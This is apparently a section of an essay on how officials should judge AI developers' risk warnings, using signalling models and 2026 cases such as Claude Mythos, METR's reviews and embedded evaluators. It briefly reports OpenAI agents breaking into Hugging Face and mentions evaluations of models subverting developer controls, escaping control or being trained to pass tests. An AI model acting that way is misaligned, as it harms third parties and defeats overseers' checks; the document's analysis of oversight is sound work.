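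A warning is more persuasive because only honest developers give one. This is why people tend to believe someone who speaks against their own interest. But it also means that an honest developer that has found nothing wrong has a reason to announce a danger. By the thresholds calculated earlier, a developer with a reputation of 50 per cent would give such a false warning only if a later decision mattered to it more than 12 times as much as the present one.

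Unlike Morris's honest adviser, a real company has money at stake even if it is honest. A false warning would reduce its sales now, but the trust it gained would make its later all-clears more persuasive and so increase its sales then. Which effect is larger depends on when its most valuable products come out.

Biased developers can also plan ahead, so a company that hopes to win approval for a very profitable system next year has a reason to confess a small fault this year. In the earlier example of a patient biased adviser, sending the message that went against the adviser's interest raised the adviser's reputation only from 80 to 85 per cent, because biased advisers sometimes sent it too. The official should therefore give more credit for a confession that costs the company a lot.

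In its *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of the dangers of its own models, Anthropic disclosed some problems, including an eleven-month gap in the automated filters relevant to chemical and biological misuse, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". His praise assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst, which is hard for an outsider to check.

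### If biased developers always warn

A system that sounds too dangerous to release also sounds powerful, so a warning may attract customers and investors. It can also frighten legislators into passing rules that are easier for a rich company to follow than for its rivals. If listeners think biased developers always warn for these reasons, an honest developer has the same reason as a safety researcher suspected of doom bias to keep smaller warnings to itself.

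A company that says whatever serves its business might call its present products safe, to sell them, and future systems dangerous, to make the technology seem important. Listeners could then distrust both its reassurance about the products and its alarm about the future. These suspicions would not cancel out, because they concern different statements.

When both suspicions concern the same statement, its effect on a developer's reputation depends on the mix of biased developers who always warn and those who always reassure. Under the two-sided rule from earlier, with 75 per cent accuracy, a correct warning and a correct all-clear both raise a developer's reputation when between a quarter and three-quarters of biased developers always warn and the rest always reassure. The mix must be more even for honest reporting to be best for a developer's reputation whatever it finds. At a reputation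 of 60 per cent, between about 36 and 64 per cent of biased developers must always warn.

### Two listeners and one warning

Two listeners can trust a developer equally and still draw opposite conclusions from the same statement. In the next table, both think there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer is honest. The first thinks there is a 36 per cent chance that it always reassures and a 4 per cent chance that it always warns, and the second thinks the reverse. Danger and safety are equally likely before the developer speaks, and an honest developer's evidence is right 75 per cent of the time.

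| | Listener who expects cover-ups | Listener who expects hype |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after a warning | 88% | 45% |
| Belief in danger after a warning | 72% | 61% |
| Trust after the warning proves right | 92% | 56% |
| Trust after an all-clear | 45% | 88% |
| Belief in danger after an all-clear | 39% | 28% |

Each listener reasons correctly from his assumptions about the industry. After one warning, the first trusts the developer nearly twice as much as the second does, and they still disagree after events prove the developer right. More warnings from the same company will not resolve their disagreement. To agree, they would need evidence about what biased companies usually do.

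### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI in an essay as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Trump's adviser David Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was accusing Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow.

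Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal of what he called "inaccurate claims" (Fortune, 2025).

When the dispute returned in August 2026, Amodei gave a more specific answer. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

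Anyone can check those exemptions, and they are evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that it wants to burden other large developers, because a rule that applies equally to all large developers may cost least for a company that already does most of what the rule requires.

Some of the critics' arguments also conflict. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, increased opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. If he is right, the warnings cost Anthropic money too, and they would make commercial sense only if the company gained more from the rules than it lost from the public's hostility.

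Sacks also objected that a testing agency would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Kahn answered that restaurants and carmakers remain competitive under heavy regulation. Either argument could be right whether or not Amodei is sincere.

A company that feared AI and a company that wanted to hold back its rivals could support the same bill, so we can infer little about a company's motive from its support alone. We could infer more if Anthropic backed a rule that cost it more than it cost its competitors, or kept backing strict rules after losing its lead.

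### Was the Mythos warning hype?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It gave access only to a small group that included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's reason, which was that the model might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test their products against it.

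Some listeners believed Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos at once. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare. The policy institute IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Others suspected that the warning was advertising. The AI critic Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

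The sceptic had a point, because a company that feared its model would keep it from the public, but so might a company that wanted people to think the model was dangerous. Holding the model back also prevented most people from checking the warning. Anthropic gave up some sales, which counts in its favour, but the partners it chose were also very large potential customers.

Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute did get access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as a "step up" from earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. The institute found the biggest gains in simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported that it could not determine whether the model could do much damage to well-defended systems.

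Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It separated two skills that Anthropic had claimed for Mythos Preview, finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. On about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal, partly because several tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on others.

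The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, widely used software that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", although it could not confirm a leap in both skills.

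Anthropic's warning was therefore largely right, though it may have overstated one of the two skills. This is weak evidence of the company's motives, because a developer that warned about every new model would also have been right about this one, and an honest developer could have misjudged how much of the improvement came from spending. Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't establish a motive either. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, but Kahn attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools.

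Suspicion also fell on people who repeated the warning. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin responded to critics who thought an explainer video about Mythos had been too alarmist, and he put the chance that they were right at 50 per cent. Someone who repeats a developer's warning risks some of his own reputation, even if he has no commercial interest.

### A risk report that was too mild

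The outside evaluator METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports for offering reassurance that the evidence did not fully support. If Anthropic always exaggerated danger, those reports would be an obvious place to do it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of later evidence, and judged Anthropic's own case inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative.

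Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before. METR also saw a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In private, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

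In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment, most of its team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

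The private and public versions of the August report allow a comparison like the one Braghieri made between students' private and public answers. Anthropic's public figure matched its private central estimate, so the company did not report a number it disbelieved. But it left its doubt about the estimate out of the public version, which made that version more reassuring than the private one.

A wish to reassure customers or regulators would explain this. So would the political correctness effect, since critics had accused the company of fear-mongering for ten months, which gave it a reason to avoid the more alarming wording. But in September Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A company hiding its alarm about this to protect its reputation would hardly have done that a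 month later.

Commercial secrecy is a better explanation for the redactions in METR's own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. Keeping this evidence from rivals could both slow a dangerous race and protect Anthropic's lead, so an honest company and a biased one would both do it. Secrecy explains the missing sentence of doubt less well. That sentence would have told rivals something about Anthropic's pace, but it revealed no research method.

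Legal duties would have favoured including the doubt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about important facts. California's law on advanced AI also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because of such duties, a developer's published statements are not entirely cheap talk. But the duties can also make warnings less informative. Companies selling shares list every serious risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a share prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the danger is, and it is not a sign of bias.

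The reaction to METR's findings is some evidence that listeners discount what developers say. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many people became much more worried after reading METR, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for some time. We would expect this if people suspected the companies, but not METR, of hype. But METR also published new data about unreleased models, which would have justified a change of mind even in someone who trusted the companies completely.

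### Is a joint slowdown collusion?

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint relies mainly on events of the day the essay came out, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

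That pressure can explain the companies' behaviour without any plot against customers. A developer that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, so one that sincerely feared the technology would want them to slow down too. But companies that wanted to spend less and charge more would also want a joint slowdown, so public agreement among rivals is weak evidence for either motive.

The subscribers suing the developers accept a warning much like the developers' own but distrust what the developers want to do about it. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, does not accuse the companies of inventing the danger, and said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies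 asking the government for regulation.

A court is unlikely to settle what the developers' motives were, because sincerity is not a defence to this kind of claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court held that this could not justify their agreement not to compete on price. The subscribers could therefore win even if every executive believed the warnings. They could also lose because public statements of support do not amount to an agreement.

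Antitrust law does help explain how the companies acted. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the developers "or at least enable" them. A company that wanted a lawful joint slowdown would have had to ask for much the same thing, though someone who suspects regulatory capture could read the request as another attempt to recruit the government. The suit also gives executives a reason to say less about slowing down in future. If they do say less, fear of liability would explain it at least as well as fear of looking biased.

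A pause by one company is better evidence of sincere concern, because that company bears the cost while its rivals carry on. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, Kahn reported. But a company whose software had just attacked another business had good legal reasons to stop, whatever it believed about the risk of catastrophe.

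## What could let honest warnings through, and at what cost?

Honest advisers in Morris's game hold back because the official judges them by what they say. He could encourage them to speak by no longer judging them this way, but he would also lose something.

### Should listeners judge advisers by their messages?

Morris compares an official who remembers the first consultation with one who cannot. If the official won't remember, an honest adviser reports what she finds and a biased one always warns. If the official will remember, biased advisers may restrain themselves (discipline), the official may learn whom to trust (sorting), and honest advisers may hold back warnings (political correctness).

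The next table, calculated from Morris's formulas, shows how large each effect can be. It uses a starting reputation of 80 per cent and an accuracy of 75 per cent. The official's expected loss would be 0.25 if he knew nothing and 0.1875 with an adviser he fully trusted.

| What the official and his advisers do | Loss on the first decision | Loss on the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| He forgets | 0.208 | 0.208 |
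| He remembers, honest advisers tell the truth and biased ones always warn | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| He remembers, honest advisers tell the truth and biased ones are patient (future weight of 10) | 0.194 | 0.208 |
| He remembers, honest advisers report half the danger they find and biased ones always warn | 0.240 | 0.204 |
| He remembers and everyone babbles | 0.250 | 0.208 |

Sorting alone helps only a little (second row). Discipline helps more (third row), but patient biased advisers imitate honest ones so well that the official learns almost nothing about which advisers are honest.

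In the fourth row, the honest advisers' partial silence makes the first decision worse. It makes the second slightly better, because a warning is now stronger evidence of bias. Remembering helps overall only if the second decision matters at least about seven times as much as the first. Honest advisers behave this way when it matters about 7.5 times as much, so the harm and the benefit nearly cancel out. In the last row, memory does harm and brings no benefit.

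Morris notes that honest advisers can always tell the truth in equilibrium if the present decision matters more to the official than the later one. Remembering advisers' past reports is therefore most likely to discourage honest warnings about small matters, so an official might promise not to hold reports of minor faults against anyone.

### Can lies help a listener choose advisers?

Pavesi and Scotti (2017) argue in *Good Lies* that some lying now can help a listener choose better advisers later. In their example, a politician doubts an adviser's ability and integrity, and must decide whether to consult her again.

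Suppose half of all advisers are biased towards warning, danger and safety are equally likely, and everyone's evidence is right 90 per cent of the time. If concern for their careers makes all advisers report truthfully, 90 per cent of both the honest and the biased ones are right, so the politician learns nothing about who is biased. If the biased ones always warn, only half of them are right. The politician can then raise the share of honest advisers from 50 to 64 per cent by dropping everyone who was wrong, but today's advice is right only 70 per cent of the time instead of 90.

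Pavesi and Scotti show that this exchange can be worthwhile if later decisions matter enough and most advisers are able, so that there is little to learn about their ability. Lies by honest advisers help less often. They can help if patients leave any doctor who recommends a treatment that a biased doctor would profit from. Honest doctors then never recommend it, even to patients who need it, but patients can find out which doctors are biased before they have a more serious illness.

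The same paper shows that some information can always get through if the listener also doubts advisers' ability and they care enough about their reputations, because they then want to be right as well as look unbiased. Morris's complete breakdown therefore depends on the listener having only one kind of doubt. However, Pavesi and Scotti's experts care about their fees and, if biased, about getting their way, whereas Morris's honest adviser shares the listener's interest in a good decision. This result also requires the listener to learn who was right, which he may never do if a warning blocks a release.

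### Evidence that others can check

A researcher who can show her evidence depends less on what others think of her motives. The best sign that this would lead to more warnings is that people in Caviola and colleagues' studies were more willing to warn when they had objective evidence.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own view of what the evidence meant. Readers could also tell which investigators were competent, so a company would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Cotra worked on, came close to this standard, but left out the investigators' prompts and code.

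Checking can catch flaws in both evidence and reasoning, as METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report did. Besides the miscounted answer, METR criticised the staff survey's framing and coarse questions. It also found that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Publishing evidence takes time and can help rivals or criminals. It also works worst for some of the most serious warnings. Cotra acknowledges that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. If officials come to expect proof, a researcher who has only a well-founded suspicion may find it even harder to speak up.

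### Outside assessors

An assessor can examine evidence that a company will not publish, so officials do not have to rely on the company's description of it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

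Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November report, but METR could say so and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A reader therefore knows where something is missing, unlike the official in Morris's game.

Such gaps mattered less in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that the report noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

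When evidence is redacted, the public has to trust the assessor. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full November report. White (2026), replying for Anthropic, refused because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, answered that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and requested a confidential copy by 11 December. The redactions strengthened the suspicion of commercial bias that an outside assessment could have reduced. Showing the full report to the committee in confidence would let a second group check METR's judgement without giving the evidence to rivals, provided nobody leaked it.

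OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work under different terms:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a term under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.
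- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, for which it takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff and any further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
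- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

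These restrictions matter most for soft information. Documents and test results can reveal a failed safeguard, but an employee's unease may appear only in conversation. If employees know that the company must approve a contact or confirm what they said, they still fear their employer.

Assessors also depend on the companies to let them in. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An assessor has a reason to soften a warning if it hopes to be invited back, and to make it harsher if it wants to prove its independence. A legal right of access would remove much of the reason to soften warnings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that even good assessments may achieve little if they have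 no influence on a company's decisions.

### Anonymous and pooled judgement

A warning cannot damage an adviser's reputation if nobody knows she gave it. The most direct evidence that anonymity helps is Caviola and colleagues' first study, in which it made participants more willing to warn. Braghieri's comparison of private and public answers suggests the same.

If warnings are anonymous, the official is in the same position as one who forgets each adviser's record. This removes the political correctness effect, but it also removes discipline and sorting. A zealot can warn as often as she likes without hurting her reputation, and the official can't learn which advisers are zealots.

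Pooling many anonymous answers can make up for this. Suppose an official surveys 100 researchers about one system. Of these, 80 are honest and right 75 per cent of the time, and the other 20 are zealots who always warn. He should expect about 80 warnings if the system is dangerous and 40 if it is safe. He can therefore learn a great deal from the number of warnings, even though he cannot identify the zealots.

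He needs a rough idea of how many zealots there are, and the researchers must not all have made the same mistake. If all 80 honest ones relied on the same faulty test, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the test alone. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. If zealots are more likely to respond, a survey will overstate the danger, so he should compare the response rate with what he knows about the people he invited.

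An open letter works differently because the signatories give their names. They share the blame, and a signature suggests zealotry less as the number of honest signatories grows. But they have to agree on a text, which may be vaguer than what any of them would have said alone. Readers also can't tell from the letter who found the evidence and who is repeating it. An organisation would preserve more of the detail if it checked people's credentials and passed on their separate statements without names, though it would have to keep their identities secret.

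### Messages that cost something

A sacrifice is more persuasive than cheap talk if a biased speaker would be unwilling to make it.

Suppose an official thinks a developer is 50 per cent likely to be honest, and that any honest developer in its position would delay a product. If one in ten biased developers would also delay, a delay should raise that estimate to 91 per cent, but only to 67 per cent if half of them would.

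In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company interested only in immediate sales would be reluctant to do this. These steps are weaker evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates danger to make its models look powerful, since the publicity might be worth a short delay.

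In the British Parliament, Reed, an opposition member, asked whether ministers had raised the pause with the United States (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). Elmore responded for the government by describing its general work on AI safety, but did not mention the pause.

A sacrifice makes an adviser more credible only if it addresses the reason people distrust them. Giving up shares, as Coxon reportedly did, does little to dispel the suspicion that an adviser is biased toward predicting doom. Publicly clearing a system that seems safe would do more, because a zealot would hate to do that.

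An assessor can make sacrifices too. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. The refusal is evidence of independence if "valuable" meant useful to the public, but only of confidence in the business if it meant worth more money.

Backing a warning with a sacrifice wastes something, such as a useful product or a good researcher's job. It also favours people who can afford it. A junior employee with a family to support may be as sincere as a rich colleague who resigns, but less able to go without a salary. Nor does it work for minor faults, because nobody will resign over one.

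### Thresholds agreed in advance

A developer can agree beforehand that a certain measurement will trigger a delay or a public notice. An employee who later reports that measurement has little choice about what to say, so others can infer little about her motives from the report. The agreement also commits the developer to a response before anyone knows whom that response will hurt.

Anthropic's experience shows how much judgement can still be needed to apply a threshold. Anthropic and METR had already disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its amended filing for a share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Two honest people could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether such a threshold applied, and listeners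 could again suspect either of them of bias.

Researchers disagree about whether developers' claims are ready for this kind of test. Apollo Research proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. Cotra thinks most claims are still too vague and would rather have investigators produce new evidence first. The two approaches can be combined, because new evidence would help developers and regulators choose meaningful thresholds.

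Thresholds have drawbacks even when everyone reports measurements honestly. A developer has a reason to negotiate lenient thresholds and to stay just below them. A danger that nobody foresaw will not trigger a threshold, so somebody must still be free to give a warning that no rule requires.

### Duties to report

When the law requires everyone to report the same kind of event, a report no longer suggests that the speaker is a zealot. Silence also becomes easier to interpret, because a developer that says nothing is either claiming that no such event occurred or breaking the law.

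California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Britain has debated similar duties. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to the government to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, 2026).

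These laws are too new for us to know whether they bring out warnings that people would otherwise withhold. The lenient inspectors in California's garages show that people can appear to comply with a legal duty while evading its purpose. A duty to report works only if someone can discover what went unreported and the penalty is large enough to matter. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

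Incident reports also cover only events that have happened, while many important warnings are about things that haven't happened yet. Whistleblower protection helps employees who fear dismissal, but not those who fear looking like zealots. If the duty to report is broad, developers may protect themselves by reporting everything, and officials may then miss the report that matters. Reports written to a short deadline will also contain more mistakes.

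### Disclosing interests

When advisers reveal who pays them, listeners are less uncertain about their motives, but in experiments disclosure has sometimes made the advice worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Their suggestions averaged about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive, compared with about $20 when they didn't. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and also exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount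 their advice.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow her advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought her corrupt. The pressure weakened when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. An official reading written testimony should therefore feel less pressure than a patient sitting opposite a doctor.

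Disclosure works better when advisers can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers were more likely to turn down a conflict of interest if they would have to disclose it. This supports rules that make people choose between roles. In the case Onwurah's letter raised, Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

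In Morris's model, disclosing funding can also make honest advisers with suspicious connections more likely to hold back. Suppose an official thinks each researcher is 80 per cent likely to be honest, then learns that a third of them take money from safety donors. He lowers his estimate to 50 per cent for that third and raises it to 95 per cent for the rest. By the thresholds calculated earlier, the future weight at which an honest researcher holds back rises from 34 to 240 for those without such funding, but falls to 12 for those with it. If the funded researchers are the ones who have examined the system, the official may lose the warnings he most needs.

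### How to read a warning or a silence

An official who has to act on a message from someone he suspects can take these steps:

1. Check whatever he can without relying on the speaker, including any test that his own staff can repeat.
2. Name the suspected bias and estimate how often a person with that bias would send this message even if it were false. Money from a donor or an employer may affect the estimate, but it does not answer the question by itself.
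3. Estimate how often an honest person would send the message if it were true, allowing for her contract, her employer and her fear of looking like a zealot.
4. Revise his belief about the danger separately from his opinion of the speaker. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and hears a warning from a researcher whom he thinks equally likely to be honest or to warn regardless. If honest researchers report what they find and are right 75 per cent of the time, the chance of danger rises to 26 per cent. That may not justify a ban, but it could justify another test.
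5. Before treating silence as reassurance, find out whether the person examined the system, whether she was free to speak and whether anyone removed part of her report. If he cannot find out, he should leave his estimate of the danger close to where it was.
6. Ask for the missing evidence in a form that costs the speaker less, such as a confidential briefing or an anonymous survey of people who have seen the same system.
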